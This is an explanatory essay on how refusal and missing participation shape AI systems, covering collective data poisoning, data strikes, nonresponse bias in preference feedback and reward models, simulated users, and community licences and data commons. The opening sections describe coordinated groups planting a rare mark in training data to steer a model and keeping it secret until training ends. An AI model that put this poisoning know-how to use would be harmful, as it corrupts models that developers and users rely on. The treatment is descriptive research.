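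In music recommendation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that changing one playlist does little, but enough people acting together can make under-represented artists more visible. Participants can choose songs they would be happy to hear, so they don't need to fill the platform with junk.

These results are about planting or removing an association, but most refusers have broader aims. A marked résumé doesn't stop the platform from collecting résumés. The theory also depends on the assumption that the developer trains on whatever it receives. The group needs a rare mark, such as an odd character, which the developer could easily find and delete from every résumé once it knew about it. A group of several hundred people would therefore have to keep its instructions secret until the developer had finished training.

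### Mistakes, rivals and privacy protections

Several hundred people are hard to coordinate even without an informer. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character and others put the right one in the wrong places. In some conditions, such mistakes cut the group's success from nearly 100% to under 60%.

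A small, careful group could beat a larger, careless one. A group with 0.25% of the résumés and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one with 0.5% of the résumés and 40% making mistakes. The larger group still had more members following the instructions (0.3% of all résumés, compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes seem to have interfered with the signal the others were planting, as well as wasting effort.

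Two well-organised groups can also interfere with each other without meaning to. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) gave each group its own mark and its own target label. Groups that had succeeded almost every time on their own could drop to a success rate of nearly 25% when both acted at once. In practice, the two groups might not know about each other.

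*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Each group's success depends on whether its own data outweigh the opposing data from outsiders and the other groups. Suppose two groups, each with 0.5% of users, plant the same mark in their data. If both want it to mean "Python", they are as strong as a single group with 1%, but if one wants it to mean "Python" and the other "database administrator", they cancel each other out. A group can calculate a cautious guarantee of its success without knowing the others' plans, and a better one if the others share some totals. The guarantees held in tests on classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data.

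Developers may weaken such groups without meaning to if they use differential privacy, a way of training a model so that nobody can learn much from it about any one person's data. During ordinary training, an unusual example can change the model's parameters a lot. The private method limits the change from each example and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1 and a planted example would have caused a change of size 10, the example keeps only a tenth of its influence. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, proved a guaranteed minimum for a group's success under this method, which depends on the group's size and the strength of the privacy protection. In their simulations on several datasets, the method reduced the groups' influence, but the groups could still succeed in some conditions.

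A community that asks for differential privacy may be giving up some of its power to change the model. That is probably a good trade for people who mainly fear being identified. The loss matters more to freelancers who want better treatment from a platform that already knows their names.

### What 1% of users can do

A group that makes up 1% of users can sometimes control how a model treats a rare mark, because almost nobody else's data contain it. The same group usually has much less power if it withholds its data, because the other 99% keep supplying theirs.

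Suppose a speech recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for everyone. A community that makes up 1% of its users then goes on strike, and the recogniser's error rate for that community rises to 30%. If w is the community's share of use, the overall error is

w × (the community's error) + (1 − w) × (everyone else's error)

which comes to 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.2%. The community's error has tripled, but the developer's headline figure has risen by only 0.2 percentage points, which it could easily miss or put down to chance. Meanwhile, every striker who still uses the recogniser has to put up with 20 extra mistakes in every 100 words.

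If false data make the model worse only for the people who supply them, their effect on the overall error is likewise limited by the size of the community. Communities can have a larger effect by striking together. Ten of the same size would add 2 points to the overall error, though they would have to agree on what to ask for.

A small community has more leverage when its data are scarce and wanted. Te Hiku's recordings of elders were scarce, and a company building a Māori pronunciation tool would want them badly. OpenAI, which had found its Māori audio on the web, could do without them. A community that holds rare data should therefore find out who needs them before threatening to withhold them. It also has to keep its members united, because a developer that needs only 50 speakers can look for 50 who disagree with the strike.

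A community also has leverage when a developer's success depends on how well it serves that community. If a published test gives ten communities equal weight, the same rise in error rate from 10% to 30% adds 2 points to the average instead of 0.2. If a hospital's contract requires an error rate below 15% for every language its patients speak, the developer loses the contract, even though 99% of its users noticed no change.

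## How missing feedback misleads alignment

People on a data strike want the developer to notice. But when people simply don't rate a model, the developer may not realise that anything is missing, and may adjust the model to suit those who do. This does little harm if everyone wants the same things, but people who stay silent because they distrust the developer may well want something different.

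### Three ways feedback can be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused the gap:

- Data are *missing completely at random* when the cause has nothing to do with the people or their opinions. For example, a server fault might delete one rating in ten.
- Data are *missing at random* when the chance of an answer depends only on traits the developer knows. Older members might answer less often because the request came through an app. If the older members who answered think much like those who didn't, the developer can correct the gap by giving their answers more weight.
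- Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of an answer depends on the missing answer itself, even among people with the same known traits. Members who found a chatbot insulting might have stopped using it before anyone asked them to rate it.

Feedback that people withhold out of distrust is usually missing not at random. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) describes two ways this happens in opinion polls. Supporters of a politician may avoid pollsters because of that support, or an unmeasured factor, such as social trust, may affect both whether people respond and what they think. Distrust of a developer can likewise make people less likely to rate a chatbot and less likely to approve of it.

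Missing feedback does not always mislead developers. A woman who turns down every company's survey may like the chatbot as much as her neighbours do. If all the refusers were like her, the developer's average rating would still be about right.

### How far off the average is

Let m be the share of people who don't answer, R the average among those who do, and S the average among the silent. The true average is

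(1 − m)R + mS

The developer sees only R, so its error is

R − [(1 − m)R + mS] = m(R − S)

In words, the error is the share who don't answer times the difference between those who answer and those who don't.

Suppose 300 of a community's 1,000 members rate a model and 80% of them approve of it, but only 30% of the other 700 would approve. Approval across the whole community would then be 45% (240 + 210 = 450 members). The ratings overstate approval by 35 points, which is the share of members who didn't rate the model (0.7) times the 50-point gap in approval between the two groups.

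A low response rate doesn't prove that a result is wrong, as the US National Academies point out. If 80% of the silent members approved too, there would be no error, even with 70% of the answers missing. If only 10% of the members were silent, the same 50-point difference would cause an error of just 5 points. But the formula is hard to use because a researcher can count the people who didn't answer but doesn't know what they think. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in a large US survey from 1980, identifies this as the main difficulty.

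An error of this size can reverse what a model learns. Suppose 80% of responders prefer answer A to answer B, but only 45% of the whole community does. With the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores, a reward model trained on the responders' preferences would score A about 1.4 points above B, while one trained on the whole community's preferences would score B 0.2 points above A. A chatbot trained on the responders' scores would therefore give answer A to a community that slightly prefers B.

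### Why the error goes unseen

If the community makes up 2% of the model's users, its 35-point error shifts the overall average by only 0.02 × 35 = 0.7 points. If 80% of everyone else approves, the developer will record 80% overall when the true figure is 79.3%. In a random sample of 10,000 users, chance alone could move the result that far.

Breaking the results down by group wouldn't reveal the problem either. The developer would see 80% approval both in the community and elsewhere, and might conclude that the model serves everyone equally well.

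A community that makes up 2% of users couldn't move an overall average much, even if every member responded. Missing feedback matters more when the developer evaluates or adjusts the model separately for each community. It also matters when a community's members supply most of the ratings on a subject, such as how a chatbot should talk about their religion.

### Why weighting doesn't repair it

Pollsters usually deal with nonresponse by weighting. They multiply each answer by the person's group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the responders. If half the population is over 40 but only a third of the responders are, each answer from someone over 40 counts as 1.5 answers.

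To test how missing labels affect a model, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the rest to call a tweet offensive. Each of 3,000 tweets got six labels from each half, and the researchers then deleted three of the six from the more sensitive half. A model trained on the remaining labels was worse than one trained on the full set at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. When the researchers duplicated the more sensitive half's three remaining labels, the model did about as well as the one trained on the full set.

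The repair was less reliable for hate speech, which was rarer in the tweets. A standard accuracy score hardly changed when the labels were lopsided, so a developer that checked only that score could have missed the problem.

Copying labels worked because the researchers knew each person's type and had deleted labels regardless of their content, so the remaining labels were a fair substitute for the missing ones. But a developer usually can't tell who is distrustful, and the distrustful people who do answer may not be representative of those who don't.

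The community of 1,000 might divide like this:

| | Members | Members who respond | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the developer | 400 | 260 | 90% |
| Distrust the developer | 600 | 40 | 15% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the silent members in each row approve at the same rate as the responders in that row. These numbers then give the earlier result of 80% approval among the 300 responders and 45% in the whole community.

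Suppose the developer knows members' ages but not whom they trust. Half the community is over 40. Of the 200 younger responders, 155 approve (77.5%), and of the 100 older ones, 85 approve (85%). Weighting the two age groups equally gives 81%, slightly further from the true approval rate than the unweighted 80%.

If the developer could weight by trust instead, it would get 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%, which is correct. Known traits would then account for the missing answers, so the data would be missing at random. But no census counts people who distrust a developer, and a survey that asked about trust would miss many of the same people. The estimate for the distrustful would also depend on just 40 responders, six of whom approve.

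Demographic traits don't reliably indicate how much someone trusts AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, found that Black participants reported more trust in AI than white participants. Surveys cited in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found Black respondents warier. A developer that gave extra weight to Black users' answers to represent people who distrust AI might make its estimate less accurate. Even if the studies agreed, their averages wouldn't show whether the Black users who respond are unusually trusting.

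### Worst-case bounds

A developer that knows nothing about the 700 people who gave no feedback can still calculate the lowest and highest possible approval rates. If none of them approves, the rate is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. If all of them approve, it is 94%.

*Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends that pollsters report this kind of uncertainty. The range is as wide as the share of people who don't answer, 70 points here, so inviting more people doesn't narrow it unless a larger share respond. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error. For 300 responders it would be about 4.5 points, suggesting the true figure lies between roughly 75% and 85%.

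If the developer needs a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the range. The middle here is 59%, which can be off by at most 35 points, whereas 80% could be off by 56. They also call weighting "useless" to a pollster who knows nothing about the people who didn't respond.

They apply the method to a 2024 poll by the New York Times and Siena College, which called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532. Among respondents who weren't undecided, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If the pollsters assumed nothing about the voters who didn't answer, the estimate would be 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

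Real polls rarely miss by nearly that much, because pollsters know something about the people who don't answer. Dominitz and Manski account for this by showing that if pollsters could safely assume that between 30% and 70% of those voters preferred Trump, the margin would fall to 19.7 points.

A developer can use partial knowledge in the same way. If it has good reason to think that silent members like the model no more than the responders do, the range shrinks to between 24% and 80%, and its original estimate becomes the highest figure it can defend.

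### Learning from people who need persuading

It is sometimes possible to learn more about the silent by changing how many people respond. Suppose the developer offers $30 to a randomly chosen half of the community. In the unpaid half, 30% respond and 80% of them approve. In the paid half, 50% respond and 68% of them approve. The payment has brought in an extra 20% of members, and only half of those approve:

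(0.50 × 68% − 0.30 × 80%) / 0.20 = 50%

The developer chose the halves at random, so the drop suggests that less willing members like the model less, as long as the money didn't change anyone's answers.

Bailey uses a random difference of this kind to estimate the opinions of people who never responded. In a 2019 US survey, his method put support for Trump in the Midwest 10 points higher than conventional weighting did. The method assumes that the inducement has the same effect on supporters' and opponents' willingness to respond. He warns that if this assumption is wrong, his estimate could be worse than the conventional one.

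The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of responding, but someone who refuses on principle may have none, however much the developer offers to pay. In the example, half the members stay silent even when offered payment, so the developer can only guess their opinions.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few users click them. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated how badly the clicks can mislead a developer.

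The researchers started with 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. They used software to group the prompts by topic and dropped about half the answers because their prompts didn't fit any group. Of the 10,232 answers left, 62.5% were satisfactory. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The chance of a rating varied by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate an answer as satisfied ones.

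Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive, 36 percentage points below the true share. Weighting by topic reduced the error to 25 points. The researchers also varied how much more likely dissatisfied users were to respond than satisfied users. The error of the simple average was 2.5 points when both groups were equally likely to respond and rose to 43 points when dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely.

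Counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, however large, can't by themselves show how many conversations went well. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. Those counts could mean that 400 conversations went well, and about 5% of satisfied users and 7% of dissatisfied users clicked. They could equally mean that 800 went well, and 2.5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users clicked.

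Morandi and Viswanathan's correction adds outside information about how people use the buttons. It starts by assuming that around 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. The correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, its error was 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the simple average. In 50 repeated simulations, its 95% range always included the true value but was typically about 40 points wide.

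The simulation was a fairly easy test of the correction. The typical ratio in the main version was about three to one, close to what the correction assumes, and the "users" were GPT-4 scores with random numbers attached. The correction also assumes that, once topic and satisfaction are taken into account, no other trait affects who responds, but real users stay silent for other reasons, such as distrust of the developer.

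The correction could push the estimate in the wrong direction for a distrustful community. It assumes that unhappy users are more likely to respond, but in the community of 1,000, members who approved of the model were about five times as likely to respond as those who didn't. A developer that assumed critics were two and a half times as likely to respond as supporters would raise its estimate of approval from 80% to 91%, when the actual figure is 45%.

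Developers can also collect feedback from people who never rate answers, for example by treating a copied answer as a sign that the user liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that the absence of such a sign doesn't mean the user disliked the answer, and that some answers attract more of these signs than others. People have more reason to copy code than a comforting remark, however much they liked the remark.

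Users also give feedback in what they type, for instance by telling a chatbot that it has misunderstood. In 109 conversations that researchers labelled for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations contained feedback. So someone who deliberately ignores the feedback buttons may still give feedback unintentionally, whereas someone who avoids the chatbot altogether gives none.

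### Bad answers and absent answers

Getting an answer from everyone wouldn't guarantee good data, because some people answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether a rating reflects a genuine preference before deciding how to combine it with others. One dataset includes an exchange in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. One person rated this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

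The researchers distinguish four kinds of rating. Some come from people who have no real preference but answer because the task requires it. Others reflect a preference formed on the spot, which changes with the wording or with whatever the person happens to notice. Some result from a problem with the task, as when people misread the instructions. The rest reflect genuine preferences. The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange clearly different scores, and judged that 57% showed no real preference and 32% showed a preference formed on the spot. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these percentages don't show how common each kind is overall.

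The form of the question can also create a preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that if raters have to choose one answer, the data will always contain a winner. When participants in that study could accept several answers, they most often accepted more than one.

A developer can test for bad answers by asking the same person again or rewording the question, but these checks don't work when answers are missing. The two problems also need different remedies. A developer might reasonably discard a rating from someone who has no preference, but a person who refuses to rate anything may have a strong and stable preference.

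Removing bad answers can also create new gaps in the feedback. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those raters tended to judge prompts less harmful, so dropping them moved the average towards "harmful". Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is reassuring, but the researchers say it is still unclear whether dropping such raters produces a better model.

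Some developers fill gaps in feedback by having another AI system rate answers or imitate the missing people. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) suggests that an AI judge may miss what users would have noticed. The researchers planted errors in good answers, such as swapping cause and effect, and had models revise the answers with or without a user's complaint. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% with it and 86% without it.

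They then picked out the cases in which the larger model had fixed the error only when it had the complaint. An AI judge that saw both revisions preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time. The figure was 34% for complaints from real conversations, although the researchers' own checks agreed only weakly with the software's ratings of whether those complaints had been resolved. These were mostly factual and logical errors. An AI judge might find it even harder to recognise an answer that only members of a particular community would find insulting.

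### Who declines to rate AI

Direct evidence on this is scarce. There is no well-known study in which researchers asked a defined group of people to rate AI outputs, recorded who declined, and then found out what the decliners thought. Most evidence comes from surveys of attitudes to AI.

Standard ways of collecting ratings reveal little about the people who don't take part. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Lambert's list of open questions for the field includes who these workers are and how many of them it takes to represent a population. Someone who objects to the work on principle probably never applies for the job. The datasets also record little about the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers can typically see the prompts, the answers and which answer the rater preferred,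 but often not how the tasks were assigned.

Volunteer projects also miss feedback from people who object to sharing their data. compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows visitors two chatbots' answers side by side and invites them to vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report that it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors don't need an account, but they must tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data, so anyone who objects leaves before producing any. The figures don't give a response rate, because one conversation can include several prompts but only one overall vote. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may skew the results.

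People who dislike chatbots may be less likely to rate them because they use them less, though the evidence is indirect. In *I had nobody to turn to*, the transgender respondents felt less positive about chatbots than the other LGBTQ+ respondents and were less likely to use one daily (62%, compared with 75%). One transgender woman expected to feel very negative about chatbots but had never used one, so a rating button would not have captured her view. The survey was small, however, and didn't measure who uses rating buttons.

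*Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* explains that checking for this kind of bias usually requires an outside source of truth or detailed information about everyone the researchers invited. Pollsters can eventually compare their forecasts with an election result, but developers have nothing comparable for whether a community approves of a chatbot. Counting the people who declined would give developers m in the formula, but not S.

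### What a refusal tells a developer

Silence is some evidence of distrust. In the community of 1,000, 60% of all members distrust the developer, compared with 80% of the silent members (560 of 700). A member who says no and explains that she objects to the company's contracts provides much better evidence.

But the developer can't tell from her refusal which answer she prefers. Suppose 60% of members prefer blunt answers to warm ones, both among those who trust the developer and among those who don't. Then the chance that she prefers blunt answers is still 60% after she refuses. The developer would be inventing a preference if it recorded her refusal as a thumbs down for whichever answer was on her screen, and it could overlook a real one if it assumed she was content with either.

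She may also have a preference that the question didn't let her express. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that choosing between two answers doesn't show why someone chose or how strongly they feel, and doesn't let them raise anything else. Someone who thinks an immigration agency shouldn't use a chatbot at all can't say so by picking the politer answer. If she gives this as her reason for refusing, it is useful to whoever decides where to sell the chatbot, but not to the engineers adjusting its tone.

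Changes in the number of refusals can also be informative. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 members of a community to rate its model, and 400 approve, 400 disapprove and 200 decline to answer. The developer then signs a contract with the police, and 300 of those who disapproved stop responding. In the next survey, 400 of the 500 respondents approve, so the approval rate has risen from 50% to 80% without anyone changing their mind about the model. A developer that kept count would see that refusals had risen from 20% to 50%.

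## What developers may do when a group will not take part

Once a developer has counted its refusals, it can look for the same information elsewhere, offer better terms, protect the group without using its data, or drop the system. These options differ in whether they respect the refusal and whether they help the people who refused. For example, a developer that scrapes a minority language from the web ignores its speakers' refusal but may give them dictation software that works. If it leaves them alone instead, it may still sell software to their hospital that can't understand them.

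### Getting the data elsewhere

Researchers studying stuttering have commonly used two substitutes for asking people. Sep-28k contains more than 28,000 three-second clips from public podcasts featuring people who stutter. LibriStutter's makers inserted artificial stuttering sounds into recordings of fluent people reading aloud, so it contains no speech from people who stutter. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes both datasets and notes that people who stutter have had little power over how researchers create them.

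Developers who use podcasts to train software that detects stuttering aren't overriding a refusal if nobody has refused. The speakers made their voices public, though for listeners rather than for this use. But once a group has said no, scraping its broadcasts gets the developer what the group declined to give, and people who object can't stop it, as Te Hiku Media found when OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori speech from the web. Podcasts also bring back nonresponse bias, because someone who talks about stuttering on a podcast is probably more comfortable speaking in public than someone who avoids the telephone.

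Developers respect a refusal better by using LibriStutter, a dataset of artificial stutters. Whether it helps people who stutter depends on how lifelike those stutters are. Software can easily repeat a syllable, but it may not reproduce what speakers do to avoid stuttering, such as switching to an easier word halfway through a sentence.

### Synthetic faces

Synthetic data resemble records of real things but do not describe any particular one. Developers often use them when real data are scarce or sensitive. Whitney and Norman (2024) warn in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic data can make a dataset look more diverse than it is and help developers get around consent.

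Whitney and Norman describe synthetic datasets that one of them had built to test facial recognition. The face-generating software let users set age, race, hair and lighting. When the team asked it to choose race at random, it returned mostly white men and women, and it lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset has 100,000 faces derived from only 511 scans of real people, 30 of them Black men. If the software used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would be variations on those 30 men. Whitney and Norman call this "diversity-washing". A developer could cite thousands of invented faces as proof that its system works for a group that had refused to supply photographs.

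Consent is hard to enforce when one model is trained on another's output. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies that collected data deceptively delete both the data and the models they trained on it. Suppose a company takes 10,000 photographs without permission, trains an image generator on them, and then trains a face recogniser on a million faces the generator produces. An order to delete everything derived from the photographs should cover the recogniser too, but the FTC would have to trace the connection, largely through the company's own records.

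Designers can also build faces by hand from adjustable templates, much as players create characters in a video game. This requires so little from real people that there may be nobody whose consent is missing. That is an improvement for people who only objected to handing over their photographs, but it defeats the purpose of refusing for those who didn't want the police to have better facial recognition.

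### Simulated members

A developer that can't get a group's opinions may ask a language model to imitate its members. Companies already sell simulated users for product testing. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested how well this works with four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They told each model to speak from the perspective of a person with a particular identity, such as a nonbinary person living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question. The study used nine questions and 16 identities in total.

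They also recruited 3,200 people. Some belonged to the group and answered for themselves, and others imagined how a member would answer. The comparison could show whether a model sounded more like a blind person, for instance, or a sighted person's idea of one.

For questions about what life is like for a group, the researchers compared answers using six measures of similarity for each of four models, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for white people. The models made similar mistakes about the first two groups' political opinions. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared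 when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where people's identities made little difference to their answers.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. When asked to answer as nonbinary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

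Wang and colleagues blame the way developers train models. Text on the web rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns about "nonbinary people" largely from people who use the phrase, many of whom are outsiders. This convincingly explains why the models sound like outsiders. Their explanation for the lack of variety, that training rewards the most likely answer, is weaker, because a model that predicted text perfectly would give each answer as often as people write it. Later training, which teaches a model to give answers that raters like, probably contributes at least as much, and they suggest this about the GPT models.

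Two adjustments helped a little. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the setting that controls randomness made GPT-4's answers more varied, but it began to write nonsense before it matched people's range of opinions. Newer models may be better at matching both people's answers and their range.

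Every person in the comparison had agreed to answer questions for $12 an hour. Even a simulation that matched all of them perfectly could misrepresent the people who would have refused, and this kind of study can't measure that error.

Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and relatives of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people would rather have had accommodation and less stigma. A developer that asks a carer, a therapist or a model to stand in for a group risks misrepresenting the group in the same way. Wang and colleagues accept using models to simulate people more readily when this supplements real participants, for example in a pilot study, or spares them distressing material.

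### Whether refusing data also rules out inferring it

Even a perfect simulation could be wrong to use. Suppose a nonbinary speaker leaves a question about gender blank, and the company predicts the answer from their voice. If the prediction is right, the company knows what the speaker chose not to tell it and can use that information as if the speaker had answered. If the prediction is wrong, the speaker has a false label that they can correct only by giving up the information. People who refuse usually care about what others can learn about them and do with that knowledge, rather than who holds a particular file. So refusing to supply information seems to imply refusing permission to infer it.

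That argument goes too far if it covers every inference. Suppose a company sells a telephone menu that hangs up after one second of silence. Its engineers can foresee that the menu will cut off some callers who stutter, even if everyone who stutters has declined to help them. The refusals don't excuse the company for selling it anyway. Drivers have to look out for pedestrians who haven't told them where they plan to cross, and developers owe similar care to people who keep their data to themselves.

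The company can respect both claims by making the menu wait three seconds for every caller. This relies on a general fact about stuttering and doesn't identify any caller. The company could instead build a detector and wait longer only for callers who seem to stutter, but this would produce information about individuals that they never agreed to give. An employer could also use the detector to screen job applicants over the phone. Developers have little excuse for making inferences about individuals when understanding the obstacle is enough.

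A bank can't tell whether its software turns down trans applicants more often than others unless it knows who is trans. If applicants don't disclose this, the bank could guess from names or medical payments, but the people it guessed about would have good reason to object, even if the bank meant to treat them fairly.

### Sharing on conditions

Some groups refuse only because of the terms. For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments and helped each write its own licence. The licences cover sets of 400 annotated photographs. The organisations selected these photographs to show AI developers what good representation of their members looks like.

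The researchers interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes on how it made decisions and handled members' data. They then held a webinar on copyright and licensing. Finally, each lead spent an hour filling in a worksheet, which started with a choice between two Creative Commons licences, one that lets anybody do anything with the material and one that requires users to give credit and release modified versions on the same terms. All three leads chose the second, then added their own clauses.

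| Organisation | What it would allow | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, accessibility work | Alterations, defamation, pornography, surveillance |
| A second organisation | Media, research, education, AI development | Surveillance, discriminatory profiling, re-identification, stigmatising content |
| An organisation for people with dwarfism | Fair inclusion in depictions of disability and diversity | Media, for-profit, pharmaceutical and entertainment uses |

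Each organisation's history explains much of its licence. People had turned pictures of disabled people into memes, so the Kenyan organisation opposed circulating its photographs on social media, especially those of children. The organisation for people with dwarfism had long turned down requests to help market treatments, because its members don't want to be "altered". It also listed wrestling, circus performances and demeaning costumed characters as forbidden uses. A standard licence that bans "harmful" uses might not have ruled out a drug advertisement, because a company could sincerely regard it as helpful.

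Some of the clauses conflict with the licence they build on. The standard Creative Commons text lets people alter the material and use it commercially, but the Kenyan organisation banned alterations and the organisation for people with dwarfism banned for-profit use. Unless the final wording makes clear which term takes priority, a company could argue that it had permission. The Kenyan organisation also allowed AI training, even though developers routinely crop and resize photographs before training on them.

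The leads worried more about enforcement. One asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and whether the owner or Hugging Face, the website that might host the photographs, was responsible for checking. Another took some comfort in thinking that people on Hugging Face are used to licences. Choksi and colleagues agree that a licence can't prevent misuse, and want platforms to log who uses a dataset and how, accept takedown requests, and work with organisations that could help with enforcement. The researchers didn't track what happened to the licences after the workshops, so there is no evidence yet that any developer has obeyed one.

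Three of the five researchers work at Microsoft, and all three organisations had signed paid contracts that included a request that they publish their photographs. The study is therefore good evidence of what willing groups want in return, but a group that rejects publication altogether might not accept any licence.

Each licence also came mainly from one project lead. The organisation for people with dwarfism has a large and divided membership, and a statement supporting Black Lives Matter had led to formal complaints and left some members on probation. A licence for members' photographs could also divide them. Developers should still approach members through such an organisation rather than contact them directly. In Kenya, an outside contractor had contacted children's families directly, which confused the parents and made the organisation much more cautious about data.

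### Contributors who wanted publicity

StammerTalk, a community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, wanted its recordings to be shared widely. Speech researchers who stutter started the project and invited anyone who considered themselves a person who stutters to take part. Participants talked about living with a stutter and read out voice commands. Sheppard and colleagues report that contributors pressed for public release and said in a later survey that taking part had felt empowering.

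The stuttering and dwarfism groups reached opposite decisions about publication, and both make sense. Many people who stutter have spent years trying to hide it, so being heard can be part of the benefit, as the title of the organisers' own account suggests (Li and Wu, *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*). For people with dwarfism, strangers' attention has often been the harm.

The recordings also had a practical benefit. *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting Mandarin dataset and reports that further training on it improved existing speech recognisers. A developer that used artificial stutters instead would have missed this improvement, and one that locked the recordings away in the name of safety would have gone against the contributors' wishes.

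People who contribute to a public dataset are those who didn't mind publicity, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how other people who stutter feel. Publishing the dataset can also affect people who stayed away. It supports software that detects stuttering as well as speech recognition for people who stutter, and a detector would work on people who never recorded anything. Even the contributors didn't decide everything, since a core team designed the project without them.

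In the United States, the non-profit AImpower.org, which took part in the StammerTalk work, acts as a go-between. Speech Accessibility Project (2026), which collects recordings for speech research, lets adults who stutter sign up online for a meeting with an AImpower.org mentor. The project can't enrol people who live in Illinois, Texas or Washington. A likely reason is that all three states have laws on biometric data such as voiceprints. If so, laws meant to protect people from unwanted data collection also exclude some who would like to contribute.

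### Data commons

A group that licenses its data gives the data away and then has to monitor how people use them. A data commons can keep more control, because its members govern the data together and decide who gets access. They might let a university test a speech recogniser on their recordings but turn away a company that sells to the police. They could also keep the recordings on their own server and run the developer's software there, so that no copy leaves.

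Data commons have become popular. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) counted 60 relevant to generative AI, from language preservation projects to archives of medical images for cancer research. Some are for people with strong reasons to distrust data collection. Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) argues that AI could transform humanitarian work if it had the right data. NYU Steinhardt acknowledges that communities in conflict-affected areas "may be justifiably suspicious" of such projects, and says that the organisers in Malawi plan to offer community control and a clear share of the benefits. The same suspicion would be justified if a commons promised these things but did not provide them.

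For Indigenous peoples, a commons could provide the "authority to control" that the CARE principles call for. The GovLab, a research group, has worked with Microsoft and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to start an incubator for Indigenous language projects. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes it as six months of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. The paper points out that the programme binds nobody, that communities still have less money and bargaining power than companies, and that a technology company is helping to convene the discussion. Microsoft may be sincere, but it builds AI models and stands to gain if more languages become available for training.

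The Living Library reports on a webinar at which Indigenous experts discussed data commons as a "middle path" to self-determination. The phrase fits a group that wants to share some things with some people, but a commons could make it harder for a group that rejects a system outright to keep refusing. Suppose 300 of a community's 1,000 members put their recordings in a commons, and the commons' board agrees to work with a company. The company then has a partner that appears to represent the whole community, although the other 700 members have agreed to nothing.

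### Protecting people who never enrol

Some protections need no data from the people they protect. The simplest are limits on how a system is used. If a developer refuses to sell facial recognition to the police, everybody in the city benefits, as they do from a ban like San Francisco's. A rule that callers can always reach a human also benefits everybody, provided those who choose one don't have to wait an hour longer.

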